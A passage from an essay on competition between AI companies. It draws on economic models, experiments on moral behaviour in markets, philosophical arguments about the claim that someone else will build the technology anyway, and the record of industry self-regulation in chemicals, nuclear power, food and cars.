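Gan describes his inputs as illustrative. Several of the most important are judgements taken from a single worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. These are the 18 months, the 75 percent, the three labs, and the estimate that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to 40 percent.

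If AI is less dangerous, the case for a common rule is weaker but does not disappear. When Gan assumes an initial 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. A racing lab would then delay a month only if that reduced the hazard by at least 1.7 percent, about seven times the reduction the labs would require if they decided together. The contest also accounts for less of the extra risk from racing, 44 percent compared with 65 percent when the initial chance is 75 percent. Each figure averages two calculations, because the result depends on whether we first remove the contest or first make each lab count the harm to its rivals.

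If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and indifference to rivals' safety are enough to make labs use more than half of their computing power for capability research, even without a contest. The AI researchers in the survey that Jones cites gave median risk estimates below that threshold, at 5 or 10 percent. Gan replies that his figure should be higher because it assumes a race at full speed. Even with a 5 percent risk, the labs would together prefer to go somewhat slower than they do in his main case.

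The model leaves out customers' welfare and the lives of people outside the companies. Counting patients who need a cure would favour speed, while counting everyone at risk would favour caution.

The analysis also leaves out foreign rivals. The result for a common rule holds only if the rule covers everyone who could win. If a rule added 51 months to the work of American companies alone, they would lose their lead over Chinese companies, which is rarely more than a year by Amodei's estimate.

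### When rivals can slow down together

Labs in Gan's model choose one level of research and stick to it. Real companies can watch one another and change their minds, which gives them a way to cooperate. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no risk while the leading AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time.

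Suppose that by racing instead of keeping pace with safety, a company adds 20 percentage points a year to the growth of its profits, while its rival's racing takes away 10 points. (These figures are invented, but they fit the model.) If both race, each gains 10 points. The result depends on the risk that racing brings, expressed as a steady yearly rate:

- If it is below 10 percent, racing pays better even when both companies could slow down together, so they race.
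- If it is between 10 and 20 percent, both would rather slow down together, but a company whose rival is certain to race does better by racing too. They may end up doing either.
- If it is above 20 percent, a company in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so constant racing by both is no longer stable.

When the risk is between 10 and 20 percent, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. The companies can restrain each other if each promises to go slowly for as long as the other does, and to race forever once the other breaks the deal. Neither needs to be generous or to trust the other's good character. This result is more hopeful than Gan's and doesn't require government involvement.

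But cooperation depends on each company noticing when the other cheats. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that develop models in secret and release them after a delay, which lets a cheat build a lead before its rival responds. In the example above, suppose that safety research advances half as fast as AI could and that companies discount future profits by 30 percent a year. If the risk from racing is 12 percent a year, cooperation breaks down once companies can hide their progress for more than about 13 months. If the risk is 15 percent, cooperation can survive about three years of secrecy. Secrecy makes no difference when the risk is low enough that the companies race anyway, or high enough that cheating is never worthwhile.

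Real companies have such delays. Anthropic had its Mythos model for months before general release. So a lab that wants its rivals to slow down has a selfish reason to let them see what it is building, if they can respond. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model could not respond.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry is split among more firms, a larger share of its resources goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, presumably because a firm that stayed out would give up any chance of the reward and still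 suffer if a rival caused a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh classify this as a static model, in which firms make their decisions once and for all. The firms can't reward each other's restraint or punish cheating, so hidden progress plays no role in the model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead find that measures that change the firms' incentives, such as mergers, limits on resources, and ways for firms to commit themselves, can help in some circumstances. If AI companies can watch and respond to one another, some cooperation may be possible without such measures, though probably not if the decisive work happens quickly and in secret.

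### A race between strangers

These models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave by having pairs of strangers play an online race for money. Each player ran an imaginary technology company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

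The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for someone who chose unsafe development in every round, and half that for someone who did so in half of the rounds.

The temptation is easiest to see in a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent. Two players earn 59 units each if both always choose safe development, and about 7 each on average if both always choose unsafe development. But a player who chooses unsafe development once, against an opponent who never does, wins the race with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. That player averages 99 units and leaves the opponent with 9.

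The 338 players analysed chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that a player's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

In the main analysis, players' odds of choosing unsafe development roughly doubled if their opponent had just done so. The researchers also report that players who had fallen behind chose it more often, which suggests that people cut corners to catch up.

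The evidence about the effect of falling behind is fragile. It comes mainly from rounds that followed safe choices by both players. The result is barely statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to make another. There is stronger evidence that players respond to an opponent's unsafe choices by making unsafe choices themselves.

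The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the carelessness competition caused. And a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who had never entered the race. Players might have been more careful if a setback could also have ruined their opponents, or they might have cared less about a shared danger.

### Is AI really an arms race?

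In an ordinary arms race, each country is better off with more weapons whatever the other does, even though both would be better off with fewer. Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that AI is not clearly like this, because the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. In that case, rushing is a mistake even for someone who cares only about winning. She compares this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. One person considers sprinting because he trusts himself to do it more carefully than Bob, who might otherwise go first, but if the ice breaks they will all fall in.

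In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) responds to the common claim that AI companies are obviously racing by arguing that people can race without a good reason. If chess champions competed fiercely at chess at an event where all the prizes were for checkers, they would be making a mistake. She also imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

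A company that says it is trapped in a race is usually asking others to accept the danger and to give up on persuading its rivals to stop. That request is justified only if speed really is in everyone's interest. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's interest, because international cooperation could deliver most of the benefits with much less risk. That is a good reason to seek cooperation, but it doesn't settle what a company should do if cooperation fails.

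The models give Grace's view considerable support. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that care only about profit will not race constantly if the risk is high enough. Even in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take every precaution when skill matters enough or enmity is low enough. Whether AI is an arms race therefore depends on facts about AI, such as how dangerous it is and how much a company would lose by coming second.

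Grace argues that people may race even when the reward does not justify it, through optimism or habit or because everyone else is racing. Gan's results do not contradict this. His labs race despite a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but he assumes that they race and then works out how large the reward for speed must be to explain it. If Grace is right, the 7.5 percent in his calculation partly reflects the labs' mistakes, and a company could slow down and be better off by its own standards.

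Her argument also has limits in these models. Racing can make sense for each company even when everyone would prefer to stop, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the risk is moderate and the other company is certain to race. The people on the ice are not confused in that case, because someone who walks while Bob sprints will still fall in if the ice breaks, and will get none of the riches if it holds.

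Grace is more clearly right that nobody should take the arms race for granted. A company that believes the yearly risk is 5 percent will decide to race, while one that believes it is 30 percent will decide to slow down, even if both have the same evidence and care only about money. If the more optimistic company is wrong, the other will suffer too. Executives who think the danger is small are also more likely to start AI companies and stay in them, so the race may be faster than even a selfish, well-informed competitor would want.

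## Is it a good reason that someone else will build it anyway?

A company that thinks the AI race is dangerous can still decide to join it, on the ground that the others will race whatever it does. This is the replacement argument, and people used it long before AI. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, mention that Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 defended British arms exports by saying that someone else would supply the weapons if Britain stopped. The argument has four steps:

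1. If I refuse to do this, someone else will do it.
2. The result will then be at least as bad as if I had done it.
3. An act that makes the result no worse is not wrong.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

If the other person would be less careful, it seems to follow that I ought to build it myself. Safety-minded AI companies need this stronger conclusion, because they claim that building AI themselves makes the world safer, not merely that it does no extra harm.

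### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams devised the classic test of the argument in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. He imagines George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and can't find work. An older chemist could get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man replies that the research will continue without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue it with more zeal.

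Anyone who judges acts only by their consequences should apparently tell George to take the job. Williams thought many people would doubt that this could be the right answer. Judging acts this way makes George as responsible for what the keener man would do as for what he does himself. Williams argued that people build their lives around their convictions, and that we attack George's integrity if we demand that he drop his whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

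This explains why George may refuse, but it doesn't show that his refusal is best for the people the weapons might kill. If the keener man would finish a new nerve agent five years sooner than George would, they have reason to wish George had taken the job. Williams's reply also gives a researcher who hates the idea of building superintelligence a stronger reason to refuse than it gives a founder who enjoys the work, because building AI doesn't go against the founder's convictions.

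### What a refusal changes

The philosopher Jonathan Glover judges such cases by their consequences in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his view, taking the weapons job would not be wrong if it really made no difference. But he thinks people are often mistaken when they believe their actions make no difference.

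Some harms seem negligible only because they are spread across many people. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, yet the village goes as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. The same reasoning applies to a company that raises everybody's risk by an amount too small to measure.

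The beans example doesn't rebut the weapons scientist's argument, though, because a substitute would do all the harm he would have done. Glover therefore considers the side effects of refusing or taking the job. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the other candidate might never have done. Refusing on principle may lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine dishonesty to one part of their lives.

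Side effects don't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do better to take the job. But side effects grow with a person's fame, and Glover gives Bertrand Russell as an example of someone whose stand could matter a great deal. The head of a leading AI company is closer to Russell than to George. If Amodei closed Anthropic because he had come to think the work too dangerous, legislators and his rivals' employees would notice.

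Side effects can also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. An AI company that enters the race because it believes others will build the technology anyway gives the next company more reason to believe the same.

Some people would refuse to take part whatever the consequences. Solzhenitsyn held that a brave person takes no part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. Glover admires the character of people who live by this rule, but he objects that their refusal to take part in wrongdoing may harm others.

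### Harm that people do together

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act which harms no one by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that were an excuse, neither would have done wrong, although together they murdered him.

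Three AI companies might each keep racing because the other two would carry on. Perhaps no company could prevent a catastrophe by withdrawing alone, but all three could by withdrawing together. So a company that points to the other two has not shown that the three are doing nothing wrong as a group.

The comparison fits George less well because the keener man, unlike the gunmen, has not yet acted and is only waiting for the job. The comparison also gives no reason to condemn a company that joins in to reduce the harm, just as it gives no reason to condemn someone who joins the gunmen to spoil their aim. Whether such a company does reduce the harm is a factual question.

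Fairness is another reason to hold back. Glover thinks it is unfair to leave work to others only if that makes it harder for them, as when one of several men stops pushing a car. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his paper, replies that people who care about fairness object to shirking even when it burdens nobody. On that view, a company that free-rides on others' restraint behaves badly even if its own model adds no measurable danger.

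Parfit also applied his reasoning to good deeds. In his example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by raising a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself while a fifth volunteer takes your place at the lift. You should save the ten, because 110 people will then live instead of 100. If you credited yourself with a quarter of the miners, you would count 25 lives for staying and only ten for leaving, so you would stay and the ten would die. An engineer who joins a careful AI company to do safety work should therefore ask who would do that work if she didn't, and what else she could do.

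### The founding argument of careful AI companies

In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later disclosed in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men helped to found OpenAI that December. In 2021 Amodei and others who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk started xAI. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, Musk said that since somebody was going to build artificial general intelligence, he might as well try to be the first. OpenAI's founders were worried about what Google would build anyway, and within a few years other founders had OpenAI to worry about, which looks a lot like one of Glover's spirals.

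Amodei makes a more careful argument than Musk. He thinks a company can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without that company, by building the technology carefully, publishing its safety methods and pressing for sensible regulation. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. So he relies partly on what rivals would do anyway and partly on changing what they do, through the Race to the Top.

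For the replacement part of his argument to work, four things must be true:

- A rival would really build the same technology.
- It would do so about as soon.
- It would be less careful.
- The new company must not speed everyone else up so much that the gain disappears.

It is fairly plausible today that a rival would build a given model about as soon, because the leading companies are only months apart. This was less clear when there were fewer of them. Whether the rival would be less careful is harder to judge, since every founder has an incentive to think so. George's case also doesn't raise the problem of speed, because the laboratory has one vacancy whoever fills it, whereas a new AI company adds a competitor with its own investors, computers and staff.

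Suppose that existing companies run a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. A careful newcomer would run only a 10 percent risk and has a 40 percent chance of being first. If nothing else changed, the overall risk would be 0.4 × 10 plus 0.6 × 20, or 16 percent, so better practice would remove 4 points. But a new rival may also make every company hurry, including the newcomer:

| Effect of the faster race on each company's risk | Overall risk | Compared with staying out |
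|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 4 points safer |
| Rises by a tenth | 17.6% | 2.4 points safer |
| Rises by a quarter | 20% | No difference |
| Rises by half | 24% | 4 points more dangerous |

Joining is justified on these grounds only if the faster race adds fewer than 4 percentage points of risk. If the newcomer's example also cut its rivals' risk from 20 to 18 percent, that limit would rise to 5.2 points. If AI would end all deaths and the race brought it a year sooner, the lives saved would raise the limit by about another 0.75 points.

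In Gan's model of equally careful racing labs, a third lab adds 22 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and a fourth adds 6. To make catastrophe less likely overall, a newcomer would have to reduce the risk by more than that through better practice. These figures are as open to doubt as Gan's assumptions, but they show that joining the race could easily add as much risk as it removes.

Amodei accepts that leading the field also accelerates it, and he says a company behind the leader can still improve its rivals' practices by example, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that a company that mainly wanted to improve its rivals could therefore stay in second place and speed up the race less. He also considers Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the benefit of spreading them doesn't make up for a faster race.

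Mowshowitz's alternative also has a drawback, because a company in second place might attract less talent and have less influence in Washington. Amodei answers doubts about Anthropic's strategy by pointing to the company's record, which he believes validates it, including times when the company gave up revenue or much of its lead. Those sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but they don't show how fast other companies would have moved without Anthropic, which no one can observe.

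Judging a company against a worse rival also sets a low standard. A company that runs a 19 percent risk meets that standard if its rival runs a 20 percent risk, and it can keep meeting it as long as someone else is more reckless.

### Mice, money and repeated temptation

The replacement argument is convenient for anyone who stands to earn money from the work, and people in competitive markets can always use it. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) tested whether markets weaken people's morals. People in Bonn chose between taking €10 and saving a mouse, left over from animal research, that would otherwise be gassed. About 46 percent took the money. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that version, 72 percent of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal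 evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk described the thought that refusing changes little as a general feature of markets.

Other economists soon disputed the finding. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the same results could support the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that people who decided alone did so once, while traders bargained ten times. They ran a similar experiment in Zurich, in which taking money cancelled a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery, and varied the market and the number of decisions separately. The table shows how many participants were willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less:

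| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repeating the decision made a large difference, while the market made almost none. Part of the rise comes from the counting method, because anyone who gave way in one round out of ten counted as willing. When the researchers used each person's typical choice instead, the figures for ten decisions fell to about 57 percent in both settings, still well above 41 percent.

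This result is less comforting for AI than it first appears, because a company must decide again with every model whether to show restraint. If it is careful with nine models but gives in on the tenth, it still releases that model.

### When the excuse is true

Each trader in these experiments could make only one trade at a time, so refusing usually prevented some harm, and the excuse that someone else would trade anyway was mostly false. Ziegler and colleagues created a market where that excuse was true. Their participants traded for profit, and each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. Each person could trade one unit in one market and three in another. In the last, any trader could supply the whole market alone, so nobody could save a donation by refusing to trade.

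When each trader was limited to one unit, 16 percent tried to make trades that earned them tiny amounts and did comparatively large harm. This rose to 32 percent with three units and 83 percent when everyone was replaceable. In that last case, the volume of trade was statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish people would have produced. A group chosen for its middling moral attitudes did just as badly, so a few ruthless traders were not to blame. Traders also became more active when the researchers led them to believe that many others were trading.

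Participants considered this trading about equally wrong in all three markets, but they stopped acting on that opinion. This is a reason not to treat executives' essays about the danger of AI as evidence of what they will do.

Other experiments suggest that a strong social norm can stop people from using this excuse. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), people didn't use it when a norm condemned the selfish act, but did when there was no such norm. In the 2023 version of the paper, Bartling and Özdemir conclude more cautiously that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. Most people would condemn a company that helped terrorists make a virus, but there is no comparably clear norm against training a more powerful model.

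*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) calls the evidence mixed and adds a survey experiment with 2,414 Germans. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey with far lower emissions. Some participants read that someone else might take the flight if they didn't. In the preliminary results, this made people choose the polluting option more often, particularly for travel and clothing. Others read that their seat might stay empty and go to waste, which had an even stronger effect. The seat can't be both empty and taken, yet both messages pushed people the same way. Participants may have been looking more for a reason to save €25 than for an accurate account of what their choice would change.

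### When does competition erode ethics?

The size of the effect seems to depend on the experiment. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao created laboratory markets in which the cheaper way to make a product harmed a third party and a more expensive way avoided the harm. Harmless products kept a lasting share of the Swiss market and sold at a higher price. Ziegler and colleagues report that Swiss consumers made the fair choice 14 percentage points more often when they decided alone than in the market, though the difference was not significant in every analysis. Harmful production was more common in the Chinese markets, even though Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others outside the market.

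*Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), a study led by Christoph Huber, used many experimental designs to avoid relying on any single one. Research groups submitted 95 designs, and Huber's team ran 45 of them, chosen at random, with more than 18,000 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of people would behave badly without competition, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 54 percent. The results varied a lot between designs, so neither the mouse nor the vaccine findings can settle the question alone.

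Economic theory helps explain the variation. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), Andrei Shleifer argues that competition spreads misconduct when misconduct lowers costs. If one factory employs children and cuts its prices, its rivals must do the same or lose customers, even if their owners hate child labour. He is more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer people can better afford to act on their principles. For AI that may be too slow, because the wealth would have to change people's conduct before the race ended.

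Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole reach a more favourable conclusion in *The Morality of Markets* (2024). They find that intense competition need not weaken the ethics of suppliers who care about consequences, because it also shrinks the profit on each sale. Suppose a pizza shop earns £5 on a pizza and would win ten orders by speeding on deliveries, so that speeding is worth £50. With fiercer competition it might win fifty orders, but if its profit has fallen to £1 a pizza, speeding is still worth £50. Dewatripont and Tirole warn, however, that non-profits and unusually ethical firms may have to lower their standards because they have no spare profit to give up.

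This defence of markets depends on falling prices, so it does not cover New York's emissions tests, where the state fixes the price and competition made garages more lenient. The contest to build the most powerful AI may be more like competition between the garages than between the pizza shops. If commercial leadership is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a new rival does not much reduce its value to the winner and gives everyone else a stronger reason to hurry.

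## What happened when other industries promised to restrain themselves?

A company that holds back alone may lose its customers to a rival that does the harm anyway. Several industries have tried to avoid this by holding back together. Some made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no outside body can enforce. Others adopted self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to its own members. A few of these efforts probably saved lives, and at least one may have made things worse.

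### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American industry adopted it in 1989. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. They add that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful company could not repair its reputation by itself.

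The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergencies. The codes required certain procedures and staff but set no limit on pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could in theory achieve by using less paper in its offices.

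Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and nobody from outside had to check it. The association said it would remove members that persistently ignored the rules, but it had not expelled anyone for this when King and Lenox published their study in 2000. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far rivals may punish one another.

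### Did the members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using a public database to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. They covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the amount they estimated was normal for its size and branch of the industry.

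Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier branches of the industry. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. But only the non-members improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their old rate.

This does not prove that joining made a company worse. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect. Few companies joined or left, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study's safer conclusion is that membership did not make companies improve faster.

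Companies' reasons for joining also make the programme's effect hard to measure. A company whose pollution is unusually hard to reduce might join to get advice, and it would then improve slowly however good the programme was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. If local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care would take less extra work, so Dow would be more likely to join. If it joined, its Louisiana plant would become a member's plant for a reason unrelated to that plant's own pollution. Researchers can use such cases to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

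The study found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4 percent a year, so membership set the typical member's plant back nearly four years. But the method assumes that events in New Jersey affect pollution at a company's Louisiana plant only through the company's membership. If Dow moved its dirtiest work south to satisfy New Jersey, the Louisiana plant would pollute more even if Responsible Care had no effect.

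The size of the increase is also uncertain. An earlier version of the work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no improvement among members, and only some versions of the analysis showed an increase, of 7 to 9 percent. So there is fairly good evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut its members' pollution, but weaker evidence that the program increased it.

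A safety programme could raise pollution by protecting bad companies. When every member has the same badge, neighbours and campaigners find it harder to identify the worst ones. A company that joins may therefore face less pressure and make less effort to cut pollution. After an accident, it can also tell a court that it was following accepted practice.

Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. This makes sense if companies used what they learned from one another mainly where it helped them. An explosion can damage the company's own plant and bring bad publicity, whereas a slow release of chemicals mostly harms people outside.

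The industry later tightened the programme. Asked about the pollution findings, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, all members needed certification from an independent auditor.

The effect of certification on pollution is harder to judge. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger direct their warning at programmes without independent certification, so their figures can't be applied to the new, certified version. An auditor makes it harder for a company to join and then do nothing. But if the auditor checks only that the company has a proper system for managing pollution, without limiting the pollution itself, the company could pass even as its emissions rise.

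### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other*, by Joseph Rees, is the fullest account of its early years. The title describes the companies' situation, because another serious accident might have turned the public and the government against every nuclear plant in the country.

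The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry after the 2010 disaster. At that time 26 companies ran nuclear plants on 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members, of whom a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. INPO discouraged inspectors from simply ticking boxes, and they watched people do their jobs, including operators handling simulated emergencies.

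INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain himself on the spot. At dinner that evening INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, about 40 percent of the total. Rees calls this method "management by embarrassment", according to a review of nuclear safety by Stoneturn.

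Bad grades also cost companies money, because the insurer they owned together charged lower premiums for plants with good grades. The insurer also required each company to stay in INPO or show that it had equally good oversight. By 2011, no company had tried to leave INPO.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that can close a nuclear plant. Stoneturn calculates that the NRC gave most plants the equivalent of at least three full-time inspectors. By contrast, the federal agency for ordinary workplace safety had one inspector for roughly every 4,000 workplaces.

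The case that made INPO's reputation shows how the industry and the regulator worked together. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to close. When the owner submitted a plan to reopen it, a panel that INPO had assembled condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

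The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reports far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents since the 1980s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but nobody can tell how much. Every American nuclear company joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was also pressing for improvements in those years.

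INPO also failed to prevent at least one near disaster. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented this by following established procedures.

Outsiders have found it hard to judge INPO because it keeps its grades secret. It spent nine years in court against the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader to protect its reports, and won in 1993. In 1985, a review ordered by the industry recommended that INPO name the best plants and those that needed special attention. According to Stoneturn, the industry rejected only this recommendation. INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely in private, which is probably true. But secrecy also denies people who live near a bad plant the information they would need to complain about it.

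Unlike companies in most industries, the nuclear companies could tell each other how to avoid accidents without losing customers, because many were regional monopolies and the government controlled much of what they could charge. King and Lenox list this weak competition, the smaller number of companies and the power of the NRC among the reasons why INPO may have worked where Responsible Care did not.

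### Toxic releases, salt, brakes and banks

Other promises came with targets that anyone could check. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined this 33/50 programme. It had no penalties, but the public could look up each factory's releases. Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by more than half, a year ahead of schedule.

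The agency measured progress from 1988, so some of that fall came before the programme began. Companies that had not joined also cut their releases. Gamper-Rabindran argued in 2006 that earlier studies had overstated the programme's success, partly because two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer and companies had to phase them out by law. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that credit such programmes with quite large reductions and others that find no effect or a harmful one. Companies may also have joined for reasons other than reducing pollution, and Innes and Sam (2008) discuss one of these, the hope of attracting fewer government inspections.

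Britain's campaign against salt has better evidence behind it. Too much salt raises blood pressure, which causes heart attacks and strokes, and most of the salt people eat is already in their food when they buy it. From 2003 the Food Standards Agency, which is independent of ministers, pressed manufacturers to use less. It set targets for dozens of types of food, published who was making progress, and left open the possibility of a law. Adults' average intake fell about 15 percent, from 9.5 grams a day in 2000–01 to 8.1 grams in 2011. Researchers measured this from the salt in people's urine instead of relying on company reports.

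Manufacturers gave up little by taking part in salt reduction. If every bread maker gradually uses less salt, customers get used to the taste and nobody loses sales. A baker who cut the salt alone and all at once might have lost customers to competitors selling saltier bread.

In 2011 a new government brought salt into its Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which food and alcohol companies chose their own pledges and reported their own progress. Anthony Laverty and colleagues estimated in 2019 that men's daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year before the deal and by only 0.11 grams a year afterwards. For women, the annual fall slowed from 0.12 to 0.07 grams. They calculated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke by 2017. They assumed that intake would otherwise have kept falling at the earlier rate, but progress might have slowed anyway once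 manufacturers had made the easiest cuts. A government survey in 2018–19 found an average intake of 8.4 grams a day, slightly more than in 2011.

Britain's efforts to reduce sugar allow a rough comparison between a promise and a tax. The government asked food companies to cut the sugar in products such as cakes and breakfast cereals by 20 percent between 2015 and 2020, and they cut it by 3.5 percent. Over the same period, the sugar in soft drinks covered by a new tax fell by 46 percent. The tax does not explain all of the difference, because a drinks company can replace sugar with sweetener more easily than a baker can.

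In March 2016, 20 carmakers that sold nearly all the new cars in the United States promised to make automatic emergency braking standard by September 2022. The system brakes when the driver is about to hit the car in front. The government's road safety agency and a research institute funded by insurers published each carmaker's progress every year. By 2023, all 20 had fitted it to at least 95 percent of their new cars and light vehicles. The agency had estimated that the promise would achieve this three years sooner than a law would.

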